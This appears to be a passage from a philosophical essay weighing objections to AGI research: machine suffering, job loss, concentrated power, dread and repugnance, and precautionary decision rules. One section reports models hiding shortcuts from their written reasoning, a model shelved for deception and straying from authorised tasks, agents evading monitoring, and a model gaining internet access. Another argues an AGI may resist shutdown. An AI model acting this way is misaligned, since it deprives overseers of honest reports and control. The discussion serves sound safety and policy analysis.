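In one of Beckers's examples, engineers want an AI to care about people, so they make it feel any suffering it observes. The AI consults all recorded history before each decision and makes a million decisions a second, so every second it feels all the suffering ever recorded a million times. Nobody intended this, and perhaps nobody notices. Beckers thinks rules against cruelty would be little help, because a bug in billions of copies could have the same effect.

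Beckers answers the objection that every human project might end in terrible suffering. He agrees that a cure for cancer might accidentally produce a deadly virus or save the life of a future dictator. But he argues that no acceptable policy could rule out extreme human suffering in the distant future, whereas humanity could rule out extreme AI suffering by not building the AI.

Beckers's argument has two weak points. First, he says we have no grounds for thinking that intelligence can rise far above the human level but suffering cannot. This does not give us a reason to think suffering can rise that far, and more intelligent people do not seem to feel toothache more intensely. Second, he relies on what is possible without estimating how likely it is. A conscious AI might prevent enormous amounts of human or animal suffering, and if that possibility counts too, his view that suffering matters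 more than pleasure could favour building it. He replies that, for all anyone knows, people might flourish just as well without AI, but that possibility does not show that the risks of building it always outweigh the risks of not building it.

Some experts think conscious AI could arrive soon. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) describes a 2023 project that drew fourteen indicators of consciousness from theories in neuroscience. The researchers found no AI system with more than a few, but thought existing techniques could probably produce most of the indicators. They assumed that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Searle would deny this, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth disagrees because he thinks only living things can be conscious. Also in 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested a chance of at least 25% that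 successors to large language models would be conscious within a decade, though he warned against taking the exact number too seriously.

Butlin and Lappas take the danger seriously but reject Metzinger's moratorium. They argue that developers may create consciousness by accident while trying to make AI more capable. For example, an AI design called Perceiver has some elements of a "global workspace", though its designers were not aiming for one. A global workspace is a way of sharing information between parts of a system, and one leading theory identifies it with consciousness. If researchers stopped studying machine consciousness, other developers could still produce it and would be less likely to recognise it. Metzinger also wants more research on suffering, but admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be the first to create it.

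Butlin and Lappas propose five principles. Organisations should prioritise research that helps prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI. They should develop conscious systems only if this contributes significantly to that research and they have effective safeguards against suffering. They should proceed gradually and consult outside experts. They should publish what they learn, except for details that would help irresponsible people build conscious systems. They should avoid overconfident statements about AI consciousness, which would include training a chatbot to insist that it can't be conscious.

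These principles allow small experiments on systems that might be conscious, with protections like those for laboratory animals. For example, researchers would use simpler systems where they could and run fewer copies. A company that came to believe it had accidentally created a conscious system should generally pause the work and not release the system. Butlin and Lappas think large-scale deployment of systems that are probably conscious is very unlikely to be justified.

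The principles are meant for companies to adopt voluntarily or for funders to require. Relying on voluntary adoption is a weakness if Metzinger is right that suffering could be profitable, because the companies that would profit most from it would have the least reason to adopt the principles. A law could impose similar requirements without stopping all research for decades.

Under either proposal, a laboratory could keep improving a system that clearly failed to meet one of Metzinger's conditions, however intelligent the system became. But nobody yet has a reliable test for any of these conditions.

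### Work, purpose and standing

AGI could also harm people by working as its makers hope. Employers would use it wherever it was cheaper than a person. Most adults depend on wages, and many also depend on their jobs for a sense of purpose. Häggström expects AI companies to wreak havoc in every part of the labour market if their plans succeed, and thinks doing so without clear democratic consent is unjust.

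Lost income is the easiest of these harms to repair. If AGI makes a country much richer, its government can tax AGI's owners and pay everyone else. Some people would gladly give up a job processing insurance claims if they kept the same income. But workers have political influence partly because employers need them, and strikes would not threaten employers who could use AGI instead. Workers would therefore be wise to secure the payments before AGI arrives, which is a reason to slow research if legislation takes longer.

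Job losses are mainly a reason to slow the adoption of AGI, for example by limiting how quickly hospitals or law firms replace their staff. They are a reason to slow research only if such limits would fail once AGI existed, perhaps because firms in other countries would undercut any firm that obeyed them.

The effect on people's sense of purpose is harder to predict. Computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, and people still enjoy chess. But an interpreter may care less about translating well than about helping a patient who can't talk to the doctor without her. If a machine interprets better, she can still interpret as a hobby, but the patient no longer needs her. A slowdown would help if she could retire before the machine arrived and her children could choose other careers, which is how societies have coped with many earlier inventions. It would help much less with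 AGI, because AGI would leave her children few kinds of intellectual work to move into, and slower research would only delay that.

Some people worry that humans would end up as the pets of superintelligent machines. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes the computing pioneers Marvin Minsky, who said that such machines might keep us as pets "if we're lucky", and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who said that people would want to be the family pet. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose argument Luck examines, thinks this would be a disaster even if the machines were kind.

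Sparrow relies on Philip Pettit's theory that being free means having no master. A horse whose rider lets it wander is still not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. A friendly superintelligence could likewise interfere in people's choices at any time, and they could not remove it from power. Sparrow concludes that people would be unfree even if it never interfered.

If Luck is right, nobody needs to estimate the odds of catastrophe. He compares the choice to boarding a plane when the best possible outcome is a hijacking that everyone survives.

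Luck replies that Sparrow's argument would also count against God, who could interfere in anyone's life and whom nobody could overthrow. People who would like God to exist therefore have to reject one of Sparrow's premises or find a relevant difference between God and a superintelligence. Many believers would find this awkward, but an atheist might readily accept that God would be a master too. Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that people could not overrule, so it supports a permanent ban on that kind of superintelligence but not on an AGI that people can switch off.

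### Power in a few hands

The owners of AGI might rule people long before any machine does. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022) warns that a handful of companies could build AGI around a narrow set of moral views that do not represent everyone it affects. It notes that OpenAI had only 150 employees when Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. The company has grown since, but a larger staff does not give the public a say.

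Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked people whether they wanted chatbots. Few companies ask the public before selling a product, so the complaint is incomplete without a reason to treat AI differently. One reason is that AGI could give its owners power that no ordinary product gives. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center (2024) asks whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI at all, and warns that the public may lose its chance to decide if it waits.

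Better alignment could make this problem worse. Governments have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or leak it to a newspaper. An AGI that did whatever its owner wanted would do neither. A ruler with enough of these systems could govern without most people's cooperation.

Slowing research might also strengthen the companies that are already ahead. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training any model above a fixed limit on computing power but let people keep using existing systems. Unless the agreement also dealt with models already above the limit, their owners would keep them and no newcomer could legally build a rival. Costly safety audits could have a similar effect, since large companies can afford them more easily than small ones.

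If only the most advanced laboratories had to slow down, by contrast, their competitors would catch up. Power would be spread more widely, but more organisations could cause a catastrophe. Someone who objects to concentrated power therefore has to say who would slow down and what would happen to existing models. Often a more direct remedy would be to break up the companies, put AGI under public control or restrict what its owners may do with it. The objection supports slower research if those remedies need time, and a longer halt if no law could restrain someone who already had AGI.

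### If AGI were perfectly safe

If developers could prove that an AGI would never kill or disempower humanity, they would answer the main objection from consent, because they would no longer be risking anyone's life. Häggström could still object that they were transforming society without asking, but a well-informed public could settle that by voting. Tax-funded payments could replace lost wages, and ownership laws could spread power, if governments passed these measures in time.

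An AGI that was safe for people might still suffer. Developers could prevent this if they learned how to build one that reliably failed to meet one of Metzinger's conditions for suffering. If they built a conscious AGI, some of the methods used to make it safe could be morally wrong. Butlin and Lappas ask whether training a conscious system to be useful would be like brainwashing it or more like educating a child, and whether it would be acceptable to confine it and monitor it constantly. People who think it is wrong to design a mind for service would still object if the system were happy to serve.

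Safety tests and taxes could not make the interpreter's patient need her again. Sparrow's objection to a superintelligence that people could not remove would apply even if the machine were kind. These objections give some people a reason never to build such machines, but only if they value being free of a master, or being needed by others, more than what the machines could do for the sick.

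## What fear and repugnance are evidence of

A person may feel dread or disgust at the idea of AGI without being able to say what is wrong with it. The feeling might be evidence of a real danger, or only of the person's own disposition, like a fear of spiders in a country where no spider is venomous.

### Heads in the sand

The objection Turing called "heads in the sand" is that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope and believe that machines can't think. He said people seldom put it so openly, but he thought it affected most of those who considered the subject. He expected it to be strongest in intellectuals, because they value thinking more than other people do and are more inclined to base human superiority on it. He didn't consider the argument substantial enough to need refuting, and suggested consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

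This is a fair answer to the question Turing was asking, which was whether machines can think. A sailor's horror of drowning does nothing to keep the ship afloat. But it may be a good reason to stay in port, and someone who accepts that machines could think can still argue as follows:

1. If people build AGI, the consequences will probably be dreadful.
2. People can choose not to build it.
3. Therefore they should not build it.

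Consolation doesn't answer this argument, but its first premise needs support. Dread supports that premise only if people are more likely to dread dangerous technologies than harmless ones. Suppose one new technology in ten is very dangerous, and people dread 80% of the dangerous ones and 40% of the harmless ones. Learning that people dread a particular technology should then raise the estimated chance that it is very dangerous from 10% to about 18%. If people dread 80% of both, the estimate should stay at 10%.

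Fear can also matter without being evidence of anything. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, point out that people's emotional reactions to a choice may be among its consequences. A government could therefore count public anxiety as a harm of AGI research even if it thought the anxiety was baseless, but it would also have to count the anxiety of patients waiting for a cure.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

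In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues had people rate 81 hazards, from bicycles to nuclear war, on 18 characteristics, such as how new each hazard was and whether those exposed had any control over it. Slovic explained in *Perception of risk* (1987) that two factors accounted for much of the pattern in the ratings. A hazard scores high on "dread risk" if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfair in whom it harms, and high on "unknown risk" if it is new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show its effects.

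The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' judgments were closer to the number of people a hazard kills each year. When several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first and X-rays twenty-second, while the experts put nuclear power twentieth and X-rays seventh.

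AGI would presumably score near the top on both factors even if it were harmless, because it is new, few people understand it, and everybody can imagine losing control of it. Acting on such fear can do harm. For example, a country that gives up its nuclear reactors out of fear may burn more coal, which kills far more people for the same amount of electricity.

Still, some of what inspires dread, such as catastrophic harm and unfairness, is worth caring about, and the objection from consent depends on it too. Experts usually judge a risk by its annual deaths, which is little help with AGI because there are none to count for a technology that may not exist yet. Slovic concluded that public attitudes to risk contain wisdom as well as error.

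Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, found a similar gap over AI. They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 of 71 possible developments. The experts saw less risk and more benefit, and gave risk less weight relative to benefit. Public ignorance is not the only possible explanation. Brauner and colleagues cite another study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier, and people who have made a career of AI may have their own reasons to think well of it.

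People tend to see useful technologies as safe and risky ones as less useful, but AGI could easily be both very useful and very dangerous. Someone who dreads AGI may therefore underestimate what would be lost by delaying it, and an enthusiast may underestimate the danger.

People can also fear too little, so a calm public is weak evidence that AGI is safe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) says that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and misjudge exponential growth. If a capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. Someone who expects the second year to add only as much as the first will expect 15-fold growth over the two years.

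Some people worry that frightening stories about the future distract from the harm AI does now. DIZH, a digital research initiative in Zurich, describes three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants remained concerned about problems such as job loss and discrimination after seeing dramatic warnings about AI.

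### Unknown odds

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. When people can win $100 by betting on either red or black, most choose red. When they can bet on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow".

The first choice makes sense for someone who thinks there are fewer than 30 black balls, and the second for someone who thinks there are more than 30, so no single estimate justifies both. People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know, since exactly 30 balls win on red and exactly 60 win on "black or yellow". Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

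Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people deliberately prefer known odds to unknown ones, even though doing so breaks the statistician Leonard Savage's rules for rational choice. Ellsberg relied on informal questioning, but many laboratory experiments have since found the same tendency, though they also found a good number of people who prefer the unknown odds. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, describe the preference for known odds, called ambiguity aversion, as ubiquitous in the real world.

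Nobody knows the odds that AGI would cause a catastrophe, but doctors can predict fairly well how many people will die of cancer next year. Someone who dislikes unknown odds will tend to accept the familiar deaths over the unknown risk, and may treat the risk from AGI as larger because she can't put a number on it.

Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, shows why this would be a mistake. Suppose one AGI project has a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a second is equally likely to have a risk of 0% or 20%. If we count a catastrophe as 1 and a safe outcome as 0, the variance of the first project (a standard measure of how much outcomes vary) is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. For the second, the variance is 0 if the risk is 0% and 0.16 if the risk is 20%, which averages 0.08. Not knowing which case is the real one adds 0.01, so the total is again 0.09. In general, if *p* is the unknown probability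 and *m* is its average,

E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + Var(*p*) = *m*(1 − *m*).

Only the average matters, so someone making a single, final choice would not avoid any extra variance by accepting the first project and refusing the second.

But the choice about AGI need not be final. If two years of testing could show whether the second project's risk was 0% or 20%, its developers could wait and go ahead only if it was 0%. Testing would not help with the first project, whose risk is already known to be 10%. Unknown odds can therefore be a reason to delay, if people use the time to learn more and what they learn could change their decision.

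Ambiguity aversion may also reflect a sensible distrust of people who know more. Chen points out in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* that in typical experiments somebody else knows the odds, so a player might reasonably suspect whoever filled the urn. The public is in a similar position with AI companies, which know more about their models than outsiders do and make money from them. Publishing test results and letting outsiders check them would help, but some uncertainty would remain because the companies don't know the odds of catastrophe either. People would still need a rule for acting without knowing those odds, and the precautionary principle is meant to be such a rule.

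### Repugnance

The bioethicist Leon Kass made the best-known case for trusting disgust after scientists cloned Dolly the sheep. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) admitted that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But he thought that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom" that people cannot fully articulate through reason. Few people could fully explain what is wrong with mutilating a corpse, or with incest between a father and a consenting daughter, and Kass did not think this made their horror suspect. He concluded that the burden of argument falls on anyone who wants to dismiss a widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition.

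The same reasoning would apply to AGI if people found it as repugnant as Kass found cloning. Some people recoil from a program that imitates a dead parent, but a law could ban that product without stopping research. AGI in general seems to provoke more worry than disgust, and the Japanese factory workers who offered flowers to their first robots evidently felt no revulsion.

Kass also gave reasons for his disgust, including that cloning would turn having children into a kind of manufacture, with parents choosing the design. A company that built a conscious AGI would likewise manufacture a mind to its own specifications. Doing so may well be wrong, but people who feel no disgust can judge that for themselves, just as they can judge the objection to designing a mind for service.

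McConnell and Kennett (2016), in *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, argue that Kass offers no way to tell wise repugnance from dislike of the unfamiliar. In 1912 Viscount Helmsley told the House of Commons that the force used by women's suffrage campaigners was "little short of nauseating". Majorities once found interracial marriage repugnant. McConnell and Kennett also describe experiments in which people judged others more harshly while sitting at a filthy desk, or after being hypnotised to feel disgust at a harmless word. They advise caution about these results, and the historical examples are more persuasive.

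They accept that feelings can be a better guide than arguments. In one of their examples, a student called Emily believes she should finish a doctorate in chemistry, but feels restless and sad and gives it up. Only later does she understand that the programme did not suit her. But she might instead have discovered that she left because she had absorbed the idea that women don't belong in science. She would have felt the same at the time, so she could not have known from the feeling alone whether to trust it.

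The philosopher Karen Jones distinguishes between following reasons and recognising them as reasons. A shark's instincts usually lead it to food, but they also lead it to take bait from a hook, and it cannot step back and correct them as people can. A trainee surgeon who feels disgust at blood sees that there is a better reason to operate and, with practice, eventually stops feeling the disgust, but nobody has had comparable practice with AGI.

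Disgust also produces many false alarms, because it evolved to protect people from disease and bad food. Someone who throws away good meat by mistake loses only a meal, but giving up AGI by mistake could lead to a great many deaths. A defender of Kass can reply that ignoring a true alarm might kill everyone, so people should put up with false ones. That may be right, but it depends on an estimate of the danger, which disgust doesn't provide.

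McConnell and Kennett conclude that repugnance may alert people to the need for caution but cannot settle the question. For AGI, that could justify taking time to find out whether the feeling has a good reason behind it. A ban on AGI, like the one Kass wanted on human cloning, would need more than repugnance to support it.

### The reversal test

People who are comfortable with the present pace of research may also be relying on a feeling. Status quo bias is an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one of which had much more reliable service than the other. Both groups chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they already had, and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had.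 In the other group, 58.3% preferred their existing service, and only 5.8% wanted the more reliable one.

Bostrom and Ord devised their test for people who think it would be bad to make humans more intelligent. It has four steps:

1. Someone thinks that increasing a certain quantity would make things worse overall.
2. Ask whether decreasing it would also make things worse.
3. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels just above and below it.
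4. If she can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The test works because a quantity can usually take many values, and few of them are better than the values just above and below them. It would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those few.

Anyone who thinks that both slowing down and speeding up frontier research would be harmful has to explain why the current pace is about right. Investment, the supply of chips and competition between companies largely determine that pace, and none of them is aimed at what is best for humanity.

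People who want a slowdown also have to say whether an even slower pace would be better. Anyone who always answers yes will end up supporting a ban, so those who settle on a particular pace have to explain why they chose it. Someone proposing a six-month pause, for example, would need to say what people would achieve in six months that they couldn't in three. Amodei has an answer because he ties the pace to the time it takes to align each model and add safeguards. So do Scher and colleagues, who want the halt to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely.

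Bostrom and Ord allow that a person can have good reasons to prefer the status quo. One is that evolution may already have produced a good fit, as with the size of the heart relative to the body. No comparable process has fitted the pace of AI research to human needs. Another reason is that the cost of changing may outweigh the gain, which could be why the United States has not adopted the metric system. Slowing AI research would leave some expensive computers idle, but that loss is small compared with either a catastrophe or years of delay to medicine.

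Risk is another possible reason to leave things alone, since a change might do a little good or a great deal of harm. Bostrom and Ord reply that a change might also bring unexpected benefits. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen medicine or music. By the same reasoning, not knowing what AGI would do is not in itself a reason against building it, but evidence that the harms would probably outweigh the benefits is.

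The test is less useful for large changes. A person can oppose both a permanent ban and a tenfold acceleration without thinking today's pace is ideal, since the best pace could be anywhere in between. The test also covers only consequences, so it doesn't challenge the view that building AGI is wrong in itself.

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test adds a scenario. Suppose a new technique is about to double the pace of research, and governments respond with safety rules that hold it at today's pace. Years later the technique stops yielding gains, so research will fall to half today's pace if the rules remain. Someone who would welcome the rules at first, and would not want to repeal them later, has a reason to support them now, even without the new technique.

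The story can also be reversed. Suppose an earthquake destroys half the world's chip factories, governments subsidise research to keep it going at its old speed, and then the factories reopen. Someone who would have wanted the subsidy and would not want to end it has a reason to favour faster research today. Someone who would remove the rules or the subsidy once the emergency was over can consistently prefer the present pace, but still has to explain what is good about it.

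### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

In a 2010 essay, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel tried to separate a frightening possibility from an argument that it was likely. The essay, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), responded to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where he had once been director of research. The Singularity Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues wrote their proposed agreement.

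He used the name "Scary Idea" for its central claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He could not find a clear argument for it in print, so he reconstructed one from four premises.

| Premise | Goertzel's reply |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. | This is reasonably plausible, but greater intelligence might bring greater empathy. |
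| Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them. | Human values have changed over time and already take many forms, so they are probably robust. |
| Once AGI is intelligent enough, it will probably improve itself so fast that people cannot stop it. | This is possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and progress to that point will be fairly gradual. |
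| Unless the AGI's design is provably safe, such a leap would probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist. | Nobody can estimate this well until researchers have experimented with early AGIs. |

The four premises go beyond fear of the unknown. They describe a way for the disaster to happen, and people can look for evidence about each one, whereas "who knows what it might do?" gives them nothing to check. For example, AI now does a growing share of AI research, which makes self-improvement less speculative than it was in 2010. Evidence that progress stayed gradual even after AI took over most of that research would be a reason to worry less.

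A risk can be well short of likely and still be unacceptable. This weakens Goertzel's complaint that showing something scary to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. If each of the four premises had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%. That would not make extinction "highly likely", but few people would board a plane that had a 24% chance of crashing. Defenders of the Scary Idea also don't need the premise about random minds. Whatever goal an AGI has, it can usually pursue that goal better if nobody switches it off, so it may have a reason to resist people even if its designers meant well.

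Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. Any proof would depend on our current understanding of physics and a precise definition of safety, and he suspected that efficient general intelligence has to be somewhat unpredictable. He took this as a reason not to wait for a proof, though someone who accepts the Scary Idea will take it as a reason never to build AGI.

Goertzel's alternative was to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics as well as their abilities. Once there was a solid theory, humanity would decide together what to do next, and he listed a pause in development as one option. The plan assumes that the early systems will be safe enough to study. If they aren't, people might not get the chance to make that decision. Goertzel thought they would be safe enough, and worried more that malicious people would misuse them.

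### Looking for the danger

In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi compared the future of AI to a dark room in an unknown building. A person entering it might panic about monsters, he wrote, or just turn on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture. He wanted people to stop worrying about superintelligent machines and deal with AI's actual problems. His example of the state of AI was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to praise Hitler from Twitter users and lasted 16 hours.

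Floridi could be sure there were no monsters because he considered true AI "utterly implausible", a view that is much harder to believe ten years later. Without that premise, the comparison still supports turning on the light, but it can't be used to predict what people will see.

Some of what researchers saw in 2026 was worrying. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts discussed openly in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Penalising a model's written reasoning can therefore teach it to conceal its behaviour. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping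 to authorised tasks.

Other findings concerned control. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that its testers found several ways an AI agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that one of its research models had gained limited access to the internet. More reassuringly, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit such behaviour.

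This evidence gives people who fear deception or loss of control specific support for their concerns and suggests remedies, though it doesn't show that AGI would kill anyone. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. People with these fears can ask for research to slow until outside testers confirm that such measures work. Someone who fears AGI only because it is unknown has no comparable way to say how long a delay should last.

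## The precautionary principle applied to AGI research

People who can't say how likely AGI is to end in disaster often appeal to the precautionary principle, whose basic idea is "better safe than sorry". Past failures made it popular. In one example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators disregarded the possible dangers of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time somebody proved it, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

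There are many versions of the principle, and they support very different paces of AGI research.

### Three versions

The mildest of the well-known versions of the precautionary principle is in the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments endorsed at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, if the possible damage is serious or cannot be undone, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective protection of the environment.

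Applied to AGI, the Rio version defeats the argument that companies may carry on as they are because nobody has proved AGI dangerous, but it leaves open what they should do instead. It would support testing each model for deception, which costs little compared with a catastrophe. Whether a two-year pause is cost-effective depends on how much safer it would make people and what they would lose by it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers such weak versions trivial because, he says, everyone already complies with them. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to many cases, such as asbestos, in which people used the lack of proof to argue against regulation.

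The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on at a meeting in Wisconsin, sets out a stronger version. It calls for precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even if the threat is neither serious nor irreversible, and it puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". An AI company would then have to show that its research was safe, whereas under the Rio version it could proceed unless somebody made a case for a particular precaution.

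How much the precautionary principle would slow AGI research depends on the standard of proof. Developers would usually have to prove safety to some threshold below absolute certainty, though critics often assume that certainty is required. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 is much stricter. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quotes its rule that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Nobody fully understands what AGI would do, so this rule would stop the research.

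The strictest version of the precautionary principle is maximin, a rule from decision theory. People who follow it choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely each outcome is. According to *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, people can defend this focus on the worst case by appealing to ambiguity aversion, or by giving bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds.

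Some philosophers reject any ranking of precautions by strength. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) describes several precautions used in navigation and argues that nobody can rank them this way. The ranking is still useful for AGI because the three versions of the principle call for increasingly drastic action on the same evidence.

### An example in numbers

Suppose a laboratory can proceed with AGI or delay it, and that AGI will turn out to be either safe or dangerous. The values below are in arbitrary units.

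| | AGI is safe | AGI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Delay | 80 | 60 |

If AGI is safe, delay reduces the payoff by 20 units because people wait longer for its benefits. If it is dangerous, the laboratory uses the delay to discover the problem and avoids the catastrophe.

The worst outcome of proceeding is −1,000 and the worst outcome of delaying is 60, so under maximin the laboratory should delay. That would hold even if a safe AGI were worth a million units or the chance of danger were one in a billion.

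Expected value does take the odds into account. If *p* is the probability that AGI is dangerous, the two options are worth

Proceed: 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*

Delay: 80(1 − *p*) + 60*p* = 80 − 20*p*

Proceeding is better only if 1,080*p* is less than 20, which means that *p* must be below 20/1,080, or about 1.9%.

At the 10% chance of extinction that many experts give, proceeding has an expected value of −10 and delaying has an expected value of 78, so anyone who accepts these numbers has a good reason to delay without using maximin. Maximin and expected value lead to different choices only if the chance of extinction is below 1.9%.

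That threshold depends heavily on what people would gain by going ahead. If a safe AGI now were worth 500 units and delay still yielded 80, the laboratory should proceed at any risk below about 28%.

### Gardiner's conditions

Maximin is a bad rule for most decisions. Suppose one option will yield 7 or 6 units and another will yield 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first option because its worst outcome is one unit better, even if the second is 99% likely to yield 15.

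The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) therefore restricts maximin to special cases. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, he borrows three conditions from John Rawls: people must lack information about the probabilities or have good reason to doubt what they have, care little about the potential gains, and face unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner thought a reasonable case could be made that climate change met these three conditions. He later added a fourth, that the outcomes must be realistic.

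AGI probably meets the condition about probabilities. Experts have estimated the risk of catastrophe, but there are no past AGI launches to check their estimates against. Still, someone who distrusts the 10% figure may be confident that the true risk is above 1.9%, which is enough to decide the example without maximin.

People may also know too little about AGI to use maximin, which requires knowing enough about the possible outcomes to say which is worst. In *‘We simply do not know’*, a 2024 paper on regulation that uses AI as an example, Sunstein distinguishes uncertainty about probabilities from ignorance, in which people don't even know what kinds of harm they face.

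The condition about gains is much harder to meet. Gardiner could argue that people care little about what they would give up to stabilise the climate, because the estimated cost was only 2% of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that after such a loss Americans would reach in 2062 the income they would otherwise have reached in 2060. Few people would notice that delay, but a delay to AGI would matter to someone who died of cancer in 2061 if AGI could have produced a cure a year earlier.

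According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred reads this condition differently, as allowing people to care a great deal about the gains as long as no gain could make up for the worst outcome. Many people think of extinction that way. But Decker, who would risk extinction rather than give up AI, does not, and a dying patient may not either.

Nearly everyone would call extinction unacceptable. But Gardiner's conditions also require that the cautious option guarantee an outcome people can accept. In the example, delay guarantees at least 60 units for society as a whole, although a patient with six months to live could die during the delay.

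The requirement of realism excludes far-fetched threats, but a threat can be realistic without being likely. The philosopher David Resnik asks whether scientific arguments support the threat, for instance that it fits existing knowledge or resembles something that has happened before. The danger from AGI passes this test, because researchers can describe how an AI system might escape control and have already found models that conceal shortcuts.

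Maximin is therefore most reasonable for a delay that costs people little and reliably protects them. A delay might do neither.

### A careless rival

A third possibility is that the laboratory would build a safe AGI if it went ahead, but a careless rival would build a dangerous one during any delay.

| | AGI is safe | AGI is dangerous | A careless rival is close behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
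| Delay | 80 | 60 | −1,000 |

Both options now have a worst outcome of −1,000, so maximin gives no guidance.

One way to break the tie is to compare the second-worst outcomes. That favours proceeding, because 100 is better than 60. But the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If they split "AGI is dangerous" into danger during training and danger after release, proceeding has two outcomes of −1,000, and the same method favours delay.

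Another rule, minimax regret, compares how much people could regret each choice. If AGI is dangerous, a laboratory that proceeded would be 1,060 units worse off than if it had delayed. If the rival is close behind, a laboratory that delayed would be 1,100 units worse off than if it had proceeded. The rule is to choose the option with the smaller maximum regret, so the laboratory should proceed. But if beating the rival were worth 50 units instead of 100, the maximum regret from delaying would fall to 1,050, and the laboratory should delay.

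People can still use expected value to decide if they can estimate the chance of the rival scenario. Proceeding is better if the probability that AGI is dangerous is less than about 1.9 percentage points above the probability of the rival scenario. If there is a 10% chance that AGI is dangerous, for example, the laboratory should go ahead only if the chance of the rival scenario is above about 8%. This calculation does not establish whether a real rival would behave as the scenario assumes.

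### Sunstein's objection and the replies

Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle are "literally paralyzing", because every option carries some risk to health or the environment. A rule against doing anything that could cause grave harm would forbid building AGI, because it might kill people. It would also forbid delaying AGI, because patients might die waiting for a cure or a careless rival might build it first. It would forbid a partial slowdown too, because that carries some of each risk.

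Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people look at some risks and ignore others. They mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature more than new technology, and focus on the dangers that come most easily to mind. They also neglect how unlikely a bad outcome is and overlook the side effects of regulation. Someone who has seen films about murderous robots may picture that danger more vividly than another year of deaths from heart disease. People at AI companies can make the opposite mistake if they spend their days thinking about cures.

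The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle that few people defend. The economist Alan Randall points out that the principle causes paralysis only if any risk at all triggers it and acting is about as risky as not acting. Most versions apply only to severe dangers. A version that covered only threats to humanity's survival would allow a delay even if some patients died during it, but not if the delay let a rival cause extinction.

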